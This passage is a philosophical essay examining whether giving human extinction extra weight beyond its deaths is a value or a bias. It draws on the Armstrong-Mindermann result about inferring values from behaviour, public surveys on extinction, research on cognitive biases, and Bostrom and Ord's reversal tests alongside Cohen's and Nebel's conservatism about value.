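A similar trick works on the sensible explanation itself. Define −p as the planner that flips the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then behaves like p. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The claim that a person wants something and pursues it is about as simple as the claim that she wants the opposite and always defeats herself, because the second only adds two minus signs to the first, one to her goal and one to how she acts on it.

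Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the remaining step is a conjecture. They think the explanation we would consider reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to quantify that effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

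### Three readings of Ana

In one of Ana's choices, she can remove either a 1% chance of extinction or a 3% chance of the 99% disaster, and she removes the extinction risk. In another, the chance of the 99% disaster is 7%, and she removes that instead. At least three agents would make the same choices. The middle columns of the table show how much each agent values removing each risk, in millions of deaths.

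| Agent | 1% extinction risk | 3% disaster risk | 7% disaster risk | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values humanity | 396 | 238 | 554 | Takes the highest value |
| Values only the welfare of people now alive, but has a status quo bias | 80 | 238 | 554 | Inflates the loss of the present state of affairs 4.95 times, then takes the highest value |
| Hates humanity | −396 | −238 | −554 | Takes the lowest value |

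The agent with the status quo bias treats the 80 as 396 because extinction would permanently end the populated world it is used to. The agent that hates humanity wants both risks to remain, and always does what it wants least.

A friend choosing on Ana's behalf would need to know what she values. The friend should remove the 1% extinction risk if she values humanity, and the 3% disaster risk if she values only welfare. If the friend assumed she values only welfare when she also values humanity, the mistake would be as bad, by her own reckoning, as 158 million deaths (396 million less 238 million). If she hates humanity, the friend should always do the opposite of what she does.

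These three agents are about equally simple to describe. The first requires a number for how bad extinction is, the second requires a number for how strong the bias is, and the third is the first with two minus signs added. An even shorter description is that Ana values nothing and removes the extinction risk whenever the disaster risk is below 5%.

Ben's choices are as ambiguous as Ana's. He removes the disaster risk in both cases, as someone who counts only deaths would. But he might value humanity just as much as Ana does and have a planner that shrinks the loss to about a fifth, perhaps because an empty world is hard to imagine. If Ben's choices can't show that he is free of bias, it would be odd to demand that Ana's choices show that she is.

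To tell the agents apart, we need assumptions about what people are likely to value, or about what counts as roughly rational, that we can't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. We can rule out the agent that hates humanity by making the very safe assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want.

The other two agents are harder to tell apart. We could change the status quo and see whether Ana's choices change, but a change wouldn't by itself show that she is biased. She might value things *because* they already exist, as people value an old friendship over an equally good new one, and her choices would change in the same way. The experiment can show what influences Ana's choices. To call that influence an error, we also have to assume either that the existing state of affairs shouldn't matter in itself, or that an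 influence is an error if she would disown it on learning about it. The second assumption relies on the standard of informed reflection.

Asking Ana what she values wouldn't settle the question either. In the formal set-up her answers are just more behaviour, and an agent that hates humanity but defeats its own aims would also say that it loves people. To believe her, we have to assume that sincere people are fairly reliable about their own values, as we ordinarily and rightly do.

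### Replies to the result

Some critics think that the same argument would show that Occam's razor fails in physics, which nobody concludes. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and they too could adopt absurd pairs, such as an empty starting state with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Defenders answer that physicists mainly want to predict events, and that we could predict all of Ana's choices without separating her values from her errors. The critics reply that physicists also want to know what *would* have happened in other conditions, which requires the right division into laws and conditions.

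A more damaging objection concerns the conjecture. The reasonable explanation is complicated, but so is human behaviour. If Ana's brain really does contain something like values and something like a flawed procedure for acting on them, describing both might be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would need that description to build the policy. The proof doesn't rule this out, but it does show that the absurd pairs are never *much* longer, so someone relying on simplicity would be choosing between Ana's love of humanity and her hatred of it based on a difference of a few symbols.

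We can also examine how a person reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling in a poker game against Bob, either to win his money or to seduce him by letting him win. She wants the money if she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, but wants to seduce him if she uses his behaviour to decide and calls when she expects to lose. Similarly, picturing the loss of music and science before she chooses could suggest that Ana's preference is a value, while merely recoiling from change could suggest a bias. We would still need to know what her brain states represent, which we can't establish just by labelling them on a diagram.

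Armstrong and Mindermann also describe their theorem as an instance of Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. This seems slightly wrong, because what Ana wants is a fact about her. We can't recover it from her choices, just as we can't work out two numbers from their sum. Hume's point applies later, when someone calls part of what motivates her an error.

It may still be possible to tell values from errors. People routinely judge each other's irrationality, and their judgements often match, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share normative assumptions. But they also cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a famous choice problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People will probably also disagree about whether giving extinction extra weight is an error, so Ben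 should present his view as an assumption, not as something he has observed.

### What would count as evidence

With the assumptions in the open, Ana and Ben can agree in advance on what would support each verdict.

| Standard | Evidence that Ana's extra weight is a bias | Evidence that it is a value |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | It shrinks when she learns the facts, and her errors all made extinction look worse | She learns the facts and still treats a 1% extinction risk as equal to a 5% disaster risk |
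| Informed reflection | She disowns it once she sees what causes it, or finds that it conflicts with things she cares about more | She knows what causes it and still endorses it, and it fits her other judgements, such as her regret about lost languages |
| Moral facts | Good arguments that an outcome can't be worse unless it is worse for someone, and that favouring one's own species is unjustified | Good arguments that future lives, or humanity itself, have a worth that gives us reason to want humanity to continue |

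Experiments on known errors of judgement are relevant mostly to the first two rows. Facts about where Ana's preference came from could matter in any row, but a discreditable origin would count against the preference only if we add another premise, such as that Ana would disown a preference with that origin.

Ben's indifference has to meet the same standards. Suppose he assumes that superintelligence will be conscious. If he would start to mind extinction on learning that it won't feel anything, his indifference depends on that assumption. If he keeps making hopeful assumptions about machines, that is a bias by the first standard. He may also find on reflection that he wants science to continue, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that an empty world is no loss. And if there are moral facts about extinction, his indifference may be mistaken.

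The last two rows are less independent than they look. A realist learns about moral facts largely by considering cases and principles and seeing which hold up. So if Ana reflects carefully and the weight she gives to extinction survives, a realist can treat this as some evidence about the moral facts, and an antirealist like Street can treat it as settling what Ana has reason to do. The same is true of Ben's reflection. If both reflect well and still disagree, the realist must conclude that at least one is wrong or that the facts permit both answers, whereas the antirealist can say that each is right about their own reasons.

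## Testing for known errors of judgement

To use reflection to help decide between Ana and Ben, we need to know how people first judge extinction and whether they judge it differently after thinking harder. Parfit guessed that most people would not share his view that the last step, to extinction, is the bigger one. He offered no evidence, and psychologists didn't look for any until decades later.

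### Putting Parfit's question to the public

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) questioned members of the public in Britain and the US, and students at Oxford, for *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They report 2,507 participants in total, though the samples they describe add up to 2,485.

In the first study, 78% of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad. Asked how strongly they felt that it needs to be prevented, they averaged 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. We can't tell from this whether they agree with Ana or Ben, because Ben also thinks it would be terrible to kill everyone.

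The second study, of 1,251 British adults, adapted Parfit's three outcomes. The researchers replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and did not specify the kind of catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll of the lesser catastrophe from 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues count someone as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they choose the difference between 80% and 100% dying. Only 50 out of 213 people did, so Parfit was right to guess that most people would not.

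Four other groups answered altered versions of the question:

- **Zebras.** The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. The researchers chose zebras because losing them would hardly affect people.
- **Sterilisation.** Nobody dies, but 80% or 100% of people can no longer have children.
- **Reminder.** This is the basic version plus a request to consider the long-term consequences. The text adds that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and have a long future, but would have no future after extinction.
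- **Utopia.** If humanity survives, it lives for a very long time without war, crime or depression. It reaches this future even after the 80% catastrophe, once it has recovered.

The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. They also gave the basic and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows how many in each group found extinction uniquely bad, excluding those who didn't give the expected ranking.

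| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In the two samples of the public, every altered version produced a significantly higher share than the basic one, except the sterilisation version in the US, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). This exception matters because the sterilisation version is closest to the childless ending, where Ana and Ben disagree most clearly. The sterilisation version still forces childlessness on people who may badly want children, so some answers may reflect that harm.

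### How much extra weight the question detects

With eight billion people alive, the 80% catastrophe kills 6.4 billion. If W is how bad someone ranks extinction, measured in deaths, and the survivors recover fully, the second difference is greater only if

W − 6.4 billion > 6.4 billion, so W > 12.8 billion.

Extinction kills eight billion people, so a person counts as finding it uniquely bad only if they give the loss of humanity's future an extra weight of more than 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thinks that loss is as bad as four billion deaths would not count. The 23% are therefore the people who give it a large extra weight, and many of the others may give it a smaller one. Ana's 31.6 billion puts her well within the 23%.

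The same calculation helps to explain the zebra result. To pass the threshold, the extra weight has to exceed 60% of the badness of all the individual deaths. Most people care much less about the death of a zebra than about the death of a person, so a small concern for the species is enough. The result counts against the claim that extra weight on extinction is only attachment to our own species, since 98 of the 221 British participants who answered gave extra weight to the extinction of zebras. It doesn't mean that people would rather save zebras from extinction than humans.

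The exclusions also affect the results. Someone who would prefer an empty world to a ruined one, or who thinks humanity should die out, doesn't give the expected ranking and is excluded before the main question. In the basic version, this removed 17% of the British public and 34% of the Oxford students. Counting them as not finding extinction uniquely bad lowers the British share to 19% and the student share to 24%, which shrinks the gap between students and public by about two-thirds.

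### Whether thinking harder adds weight

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims, focus on the immediate harm and neglect the long-term consequences. Matthew Warren, who covered the study for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, suggests that cognitive biases cause this and that more careful reflection might overcome them. If he is right, the common error makes extinction seem less bad than people would think it on reflection, which is the opposite of the error Ben accuses Ana of.

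The effect of the reminder is the best evidence for this. The reminder gave participants almost no information they couldn't have worked out themselves, since everybody knows that an extinct species has no future. Yet the share who found extinction uniquely bad was 27 percentage points higher with it in Britain and 21 points higher in the US. At least some people's first answers seem to have left out something they consider relevant, which is an error by the standard of informed reflection.

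There are two reasons to be cautious. First, the reminder printed "the long-term consequences" in bold, so participants may have guessed what the researchers thought was important. A fairer comparison would give another group an equally long reminder that the 80% catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people who had families and plans. If that lowered the share just as much, the experiment would mostly show that people give weight to whatever someone has just mentioned. Second, only participants who saw the reminder read that humanity can recover. Someone who assumed that the survivors were doomed would reasonably see little difference between 80% and 100%.

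Half of the British participants and about 60% of the Americans still chose the first difference after the reminder. Some may have thought about the future and decided, like Ben, that people who never exist lose nothing.

The researchers also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. In both countries, people who did better on the test were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The reported odds ratios per correct answer are 1.6 for Britain and 1.2 for the US, though the British figure looks like a misprint, because the coefficient printed next to it (0.15) would give about 1.16. An odds ratio of 1.2 is a modest effect. If 20% of people who got no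 puzzles right found extinction uniquely bad, about 30% of those who got three right would.

This is weak evidence against Ana's preference being a simple error. Simple errors should become rarer as people get better at catching themselves, but people who solve such puzzles may also have more education or be more likely to have come across Parfit's argument. The sample of people devoted to reducing existential risk adds little evidence. Only 65 of them reached the main question, and the researchers picked them because they already considered the cause the most important one. Their answers suggest that the question measures something people act on, but not that expertise leads to their view.

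The utopia version, which produced the highest shares, changes the facts about the future as well as drawing attention to them. Anyone who cares about welfare should mind extinction more if it prevents a paradise, just as losing a winning lottery ticket is worse than losing a worthless one. The rise in Britain from 50% with the reminder to 77% with the utopia version therefore comes from describing a better future, not from correcting a mistake. It shows that people's judgements respond to how good the future would be, as we would expect if their preference were a value.

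The utopia result applies to the actual world only if the actual future will be very good. In the first study, Americans on average expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.51), as did those who were more optimistic in general (0.32). So part of Ana's extra weight may depend on how good she expects the future to be. If she expects a good future only because she is optimistic in general, that part is open to correction.

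### Extinction against healthcare and schools

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the US and China. In the three samples that answered a question about humanity going extinct within about a century, 66% to 70% said it would be bad, 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. A fair number of people therefore share Ben's view, depending on how he interprets the question. Most participants imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, but on average they thought extinction would be bad even without the suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those dying, which is the only one of the three that Ben would accept.

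How important people consider reducing extinction risk depends on what else the question mentions. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether it should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society, 63% agreed. When they asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower.

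Low estimates of the risk don't explain this. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% for extinction to become the top priority. The median Chinese participant's answers were 15% and 40%. A 30% chance of killing eight billion people is 2.4 billion expected deaths, which is a very high threshold for putting extinction ahead of healthcare. But participants' answers may have been sensible if they doubted that governments can do much about extinction, because how much to spend on a risk depends on how far the spending would reduce it. Most participants thought some reduction was possible, but Coleman and colleagues didn't ask in detail how much.

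They then tried to change people's minds in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. One group first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, then answered the same question about everyone on Earth. Considering the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. If only expected deaths mattered, the drop should have been far greater. Someone who names 50% for the city should name about 0.006% for the world, which has 8,000 times as many people. When participants then divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five everyday issues, the two groups hardly differed.

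In the last experiment, with 568 Americans, one group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. Most of them could do it by the end. Their thresholds and priorities were almost the same as the untrained group's. The only notable change was that they thought extinction less likely (a median of 5% instead of 12%).

A couple of sentences can apparently change how bad people say extinction is, but a lesson in arithmetic hardly affects what they would do about it. If people gave extinction a low priority only because they couldn't handle large numbers, the lesson should have raised that priority. Perhaps they think people alive now have a stronger claim than people who might live later, a possibility that Coleman and colleagues mention but didn't examine closely. That would be a moral view much like Ben's, and we couldn't dismiss it as an error of judgement.

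Other surveys are less useful here because they ask about something else. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to name likely causes of extinction, but not to judge how bad it would be. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* describes a survey that measured, among other things, whether 1,409 US adults thought the end of the world would be good or bad. But "the end of the world" may not mean extinction. The social psychologist Matthew Billet explains in LatestLY's *American Apocalypse* that some people mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation, sometimes followed by a utopia. Looking forward to that does not imply indifference to human extinction. Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* outlines a project that would ask about extinction more directly and allows that some people may be indifferent to it or even welcome it.

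### Errors that could inflate the preference

People tend to treat the fact that something exists as evidence that it is good. The psychologist Scott Eidelman and his colleagues found this in a series of experiments, and *Status Quo Institution Bias*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes their summary. In two studies, people rated an existing state of affairs more highly than an alternative. In another, people found a form more attractive the more common the researchers said it was. People also tend to favor things that have existed longer, and *Longer is Better?*, a University of Arkansas press release on later work by Eidelman's group, warns that a long history may lend legitimacy even to torture.

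Ana may value a world with people in it more highly just because it exists and has existed for a long time. But Schubert's participants live in the same world, and most of them didn't give extinction a large extra weight. If existence bias affects these judgements, it is too weak on its own to give most people a preference as strong as Ana's. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases*, a 2016 paper, argues that the bias varies with how much a person resists change. If Ana welcomes new customs and technologies but still objects to a world without people, her preference is less likely to come from a general liking for whatever exists.

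A related result is harder to interpret. In the poster *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues compared a humanity of one million people at a time lasting 300,000 years with a humanity of one billion at a time lasting 300 years. People preferred the longer future, even though the total number of people and their happiness were the same. They seem to want humanity to continue for reasons unrelated to the amount of welfare. That preference could be a final value or a habit of rating things more highly for lasting longer. The researchers hypothesize that people find more meaning in their own lives if they know humanity will go on, which would make the preference partly about themselves.

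Percentages can mislead as well. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes an experiment in which people rated their support for an airport safety measure from 0 to 20. "Saving 150 lives" averaged 10.4, and "saving 98% of 150 lives" averaged 13.6, although it saves fewer people. This is probably because 150 lives is hard to judge on its own, while 98% is clearly close to the maximum. Extinction would kill 100% of people, so describing it as a percentage may make it seem worse than it should.

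Vivid stories, such as those in films, may well lead Ana to overestimate the probability of extinction. Yudkowsky complains that journalists treat *The Terminator* almost as a historical precedent, and he points out that extra detail can make a danger seem more pressing even though it makes the danger less likely. In one study, business students due to fly to Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for the same insurance on the whole trip. Vivid stories have less effect on the extra weight Ana gives extinction, because we worked that out from a choice in which the probabilities were given.

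It is also much easier to film people dying than an absence of people. Vivid images of the victims make both the 80% catastrophe and extinction look terrible, which makes the first difference seem larger. If Schubert and colleagues are right that people focus on the victims, imagery mostly works against Ana's preference.

### Errors that could deflate it

Scope neglect is the failure to respond to the size of a problem. Yudkowsky introduces it with an experiment in which three groups said how much they would pay in tax to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The averages were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A common explanation is that people imagine one exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how that image makes them feel. Another is that they have a set amount in mind for "the environment" and offer it whatever the question is. People also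 neglect scope when human lives are at stake. When researchers raised the stated number of deaths from a risk in drinking water 600-fold, people were willing to pay only four times as much to remove it.

Psychic numbing is the emotional side of this. Yudkowsky cites evidence that our sense of the loss grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of deaths. Suppose, as a rough model, that every tenfold increase in deaths adds one unit of distress. In Parfit's question, the 80% catastrophe then causes 9.8 units and extinction 9.9. The difference between no catastrophe and the 80% catastrophe therefore feels about a hundred times greater than the difference between the 80% catastrophe and extinction, though it involves only four times as many deaths.

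Counting future people hardly helps. If we also count as deaths the 100 trillion lives in the smallest future that Greaves and MacAskill tabulate, extinction comes to 14 units. The second difference is then 4.2 units, still less than half of the first. A numbed person could believe in an enormous future, count everyone in it, and still feel that the deaths of the first 80% were the greater loss.

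People may also avoid the subject. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) list avoiding thoughts about death among the barriers that keep people from engaging with warnings about extinction. They wanted to find messages that mobilise the public on AI, and a warning can fail to mobilise even someone who strongly opposes extinction.

Yudkowsky also thinks that very large death tolls, and extinction above all, put people into a different mode of thinking. People who would never hurt a child hear about a danger to the whole species and wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive. This is his impression from conversations, not an experimental result, and some people who say such things may have thought about them carefully. But he describes a recognisable way of talking, in which people discuss extinction as an abstract topic and forget about the children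 who would die.

### Running the tests on Ana

Ana can't rule out a bias by introspection alone. Yudkowsky reports that people whose judgements had been shifted by irrelevant information usually denied it, and that warning them about the effect did little or nothing to reduce it. She needs to change the question and see whether her answer changes.

She can start by describing each outcome by the number of survivors instead of the percentage killed. A disaster that kills 99% of people becomes one that leaves 80 million alive, and extinction becomes one that leaves nobody alive. If she used to treat a 1% risk of extinction as equal to a 5% risk of the lesser disaster, and now says 3%, half of the extra weight she gave extinction came from the wording.

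Next, Ana can vary how long humanity would otherwise last, from a thousand years to a million. At ten billion lives per century, the shorter future contains 100 billion lives and the longer one 100 trillion. If she says 5% both times, either the number of lives isn't what she cares about or she can't feel the difference. To find out which, she should compare the two futures side by side and ask whether losing the longer one would be worse. If she says it would be far worse, her original 5% was too low for the million-year future, and correcting the error would increase her extra weight. Ben may not like that result, but anyone who asks Ana to correct for bias has to accept corrections that raise the weight as well as those that lower it.

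### Running the tests on Ben

Ben chose arms control over pandemic defence by comparing expected deaths, so he doesn't have the numbness to large death tolls that the bird experiment would suggest. But he counts the empty world as zero, which could come from a principle or from a failure to feel anything about something so large and abstract.

A small case can help to tell them apart. Imagine an island community of a hundred people, unknown to outsiders, with their own language and songs. They all choose not to have children, and the last of them dies contentedly in old age. If Ben feels that something has been lost, he can't explain his calm about human extinction by saying that nobody would be left to miss humanity, because nobody is left to miss the islanders either. He would be feeling a loss for a hundred people but not for eight billion, which is what we would expect from numbing.

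His enthusiasm for the singularity should be tested too. In one of Eidelman's experiments, imagining an event made people think it more likely, which in turn made them rate it more favourably. Years of imagining the singularity may have had the same effect on him. Yudkowsky also describes research in which telling people about a technology's benefits lowered their estimate of its risks, even though the information had no bearing on the risks. Yudkowsky admits to a similar mistake. He once expected the largest benefits of all from AI and felt no anxiety about it, but after more detailed work he came to think that more powerful technologies also carried more difficult risks. The best question to press the enthusiast on is therefore the earlier one about an ending without machines, because it gives him nothing to be excited about.

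Ben can also take the reminder and utopia tests. Suppose that without the singularity humans would live for a million years in peace and good health. If he starts to mind extinction, his indifference depended partly on a low opinion of what humans would do with the time. If he doesn't, and he feels no loss over the islanders either, none of these errors explains his view. Ana will then have to argue against his principle that nothing is lost unless someone is there to lose it.

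## Testing for attachment to the status quo

Ben can also accuse Ana of status quo bias, which means preferring a state of affairs only because it is the present one. Judging by the surveys, most people's general liking for whatever exists is too weak to give them a preference like hers, but Ana may be more attached to the present than most people.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews evidence that status quo bias is common. In one study, economists asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group that already had much more reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% kept the less reliable service, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

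Another experiment is harder to interpret. Researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then let them swap. About 90% kept their gift, though with random gifts roughly half should have preferred the other one. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which need not be irrational. But they don't accept this defence in ethics, where they think the task is to judge outcomes soundly rather than report what one likes. So Ana can't defend her preference just by saying she is fond of humanity if she also claims its end would be worse from everyone's point of view.

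### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed their test for people who oppose raising human intelligence, even by a medically safe method. It has four steps:

1. Someone judges that a change would make things worse overall. For example, they think that if everyone were more intelligent, people would get bored more easily and invent deadlier weapons.
2. We ask about the opposite change. Would it be good to make everyone less intelligent?
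3. If they think that would be worse too, they believe that the present level is a local optimum, which means that it is better than any level slightly above or below it.
4. We ask them why. If they have no good answer, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Intelligence could take a wide range of values, and few of them can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if our current level were one. Someone who opposes a change but would welcome the opposite change passes the test immediately. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, opposes genetic enhancement partly because it gives parents more influence over their children, and he seems to think they already have too much.

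The test shifts the burden of proof to people who defend the status quo, but it doesn't show that the present state could be better. Evolution, for example, has probably found a good ratio of heart size to body size. Americans might reasonably keep their units of measurement because switching to metric would cost so much. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. It is also less surprising for the present state to be the best one if people have been adjusting it, just as an office is often at a comfortable temperature because the people in it keep changing the thermostat.

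### The double reversal test

Since people can answer the first test by appealing to the costs or risks of change, Bostrom and Ord add a second. Suppose average intelligence is 100 points, a poison would take away 10, and a safe gene therapy would permanently add 10.

1. The poison gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Intelligence will fall to 90 without the therapy and stay at 100 with it. Surely people should take the therapy.
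2. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. The therapy is permanent, so intelligence will rise to 110 if nobody does anything. Should people put more poison in the water to stay at 100? Bostrom and Ord think this would be absurd.
3. Anyone who refuses to add poison accepts that, all things considered, it is better to let intelligence rise to 110. But people could have reached the same 110 by taking the therapy when there was no poison, so they have strong reason to think that would have been good too.

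"The status quo" can mean the present level or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. These two meanings conflict in the second step, which helps to show how much of someone's opposition came from favouring the present level. Their refusal is also an overall judgement, so it already takes into account the costs and risks of change.

The second test is also limited because it compares only consequences. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to alter people, but fine to let them recover from a poison, can consistently answer the two cases differently. The test doesn't always favour change. If people took growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height, and the cause of the fall then disappeared, they might sensibly stop taking the hormone.

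### Objections to the tests

Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the first test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof. He also disputes their example of a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, so Bostrom and Ord treat uncertainty about the results as a strong reason for enhancement. Clarke agrees that the enhanced tribe would probably live longer, but he sees no good reason to think they would be happier, since people in pre-industrial groups seem to be at least as happy as people in modern societies. Ben could use the tribe to argue for superintelligence, and Ana could give Clarke's reply.

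Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, questions whether we should try to remove status quo bias at all, because such inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. That may be a good reason to be careful about change. But as Bostrom and Ord point out, what helps a creature pass on its genes need not make its life go well, so adaptive value is a poor reason to think the present state is better.

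### A button that starts humanity

In its published form, the reversal test barely challenges Ana's preference. Ana thinks it would be terrible for the population to fall from eight billion to zero, and she may also dislike a rise to 16 billion. But Bostrom and Ord admit that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. It would be no great coincidence if the best population lay between zero and 16 billion. We can also apply the test to the length of humanity's future. Ana thinks a shorter future would be worse and a longer one better, so she passes this version as easily as Sandel does.

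Ben suspects that Ana favours humanity because it is already here. We can test this by keeping the same two outcomes, a world with people and a world without them, and changing which one is the present state. Ana imagines that she is a visitor from a distant planet, that Earth has never had humans, and that she can press a button to start humanity. Would she pay as much to press it as she pays to keep humanity?

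The comparison is fair only if the two cases otherwise match. Nobody dies when humanity fails to begin, so we should compare the button with the childless ending, not with a catastrophe. The new humanity should also have the future that ours would have from today, without repeating our past. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, similarly compares possible worlds that share our past and differ in whether humans go extinct, setting aside whether history has been worth it. Schopenhauer thought it would have been better if Earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon. Someone could agree with him about the past and still want humanity to continue now that it exists.

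If we count the 7.92 billion deaths in the 99% disaster as one unit, Ana gives extinction about four units of weight beyond its own deaths. Suppose all four units remain after the earlier check, so she treats a 1% chance of the childless ending as equal to a 4% chance of the disaster.

As the visitor, she can either give humanity a 1% chance of beginning or protect a third planet, also with eight billion people, from a chance of the 99% disaster. If it made no difference that humanity already exists, she should again be indifferent at 4%. Suppose she says 1%. Writing V for the value she puts on creating humanity:

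1% × V = 1% × 7.92 billion, so V = 7.92 billion, or one unit.

She gives one unit to creating humanity, and the other three, worth about 23.7 billion deaths, depend on humanity already existing. If those three units are a bias, she should weigh extinction as eight billion deaths plus about 7.9 billion, or 15.9 billion in total. She should then treat a 1% chance of extinction as being as bad as a 2% chance of the 99% disaster, not 5%.

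The remaining unit can't come from attachment to the present, because in the button case the present is an empty Earth, so Ben has to explain it some other way. He also can't dismiss the other three, since the test shows what they depend on but doesn't show that they are an error. Doubts about whether anyone has a duty to create happy people don't explain those three units, because nobody creates any in the childless ending either.

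### Conserving what already exists

The best defence of the other three units comes from *Rescuing conservatism* by the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), which defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. Like Parfit, Cohen uses "bias" to mean a pattern of concern, not an error. He distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount or type of value in it. We can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, as a curator may want to keep this painting rather than an equally good one, or because of its relation to us, as a widow may value her husband's watch.

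*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) turns the first idea into the principle that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. One example is the biblical story of Job. God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Job still has reason to regret their deaths, however good the new children are. On this principle, losing a valuable thing is worse than failing to gain an equally valuable one, and Ana's answers fit this pattern.

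Nebel also explains how the principle could help someone pass the reversal test. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence could say that either change would damage something valuable that exists now, such as our ways of life. Nebel considers this only a partial defense, because the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh the damage. He uses "status quo bias" more broadly than Bostrom and Ord do, for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, even if there is a deeper reason for the preference. He can therefore conclude that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational.

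Cohen thought the reversal test didn't apply to his view because Bostrom and Ord discuss only the value of consequences, while he denied that our duties depend only on consequences. Nebel argues that the test does apply, because if we have reason to preserve something, an outcome in which we preserve it may be better in that respect. This matters to Ana because she ranks outcomes, so she can't avoid the test by calling her preference a duty.

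A critic may reply that the Job example depends entirely on love. Job misses those particular children because he loved them, and a stranger who never met the family has much less reason to prefer the first ten to the second ten. Nebel says he intends such cases only as analogies. But if the critic is right, Ana's three units rest on a partial reason, her own tie to humanity, and not on a reason for everyone to conserve what exists.

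We can separate the two by asking the visitor about an Earth where humanity does exist. She has no tie to it, but it is already there. Suppose she answers as follows, with the disaster always striking people who have no special connection to her:

| Ana's standpoint | What she can do | Equally good alternative | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Remove a 1% chance that humanity ends without early deaths | Remove a 4% chance of the 99% disaster | Four units |
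| Visitor | Remove a 1% chance that humanity ends without early deaths | Remove a 3% chance of the 99% disaster | Three units |
| Visitor | Add a 1% chance that humanity begins | Remove a 1% chance of the 99% disaster | One unit |

One unit then comes from being human, and two come from the fact that humanity exists. Those two units could reflect either Cohen's reason or plain status quo bias.

### Telling conservation from habit

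Cohen's principle only supports preserving things that are valuable, so we should look at how Ana treats things that aren't valuable. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic from the left side of the road to the right at no cost. The signs change overnight, and every driver wakes up remembering how to drive on the right. If Ana would still give up a lot to keep traffic on the left, she probably favours whatever is already in place. If she doesn't mind the change, she at least doesn't favour the present in everything.

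We can also change what exists. Suppose a different species, whose lives are as good as ours, lives on Earth, and humans could painlessly replace it. If Ana cares about conserving valuable things, she should want to keep the other species. Her preference then depends on the starting point. Writing x for the world with humans and y for the world with the other species, she prefers x to y when x exists and y to x when y exists:

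x ≻ₓ y and y ≻ᵧ x.

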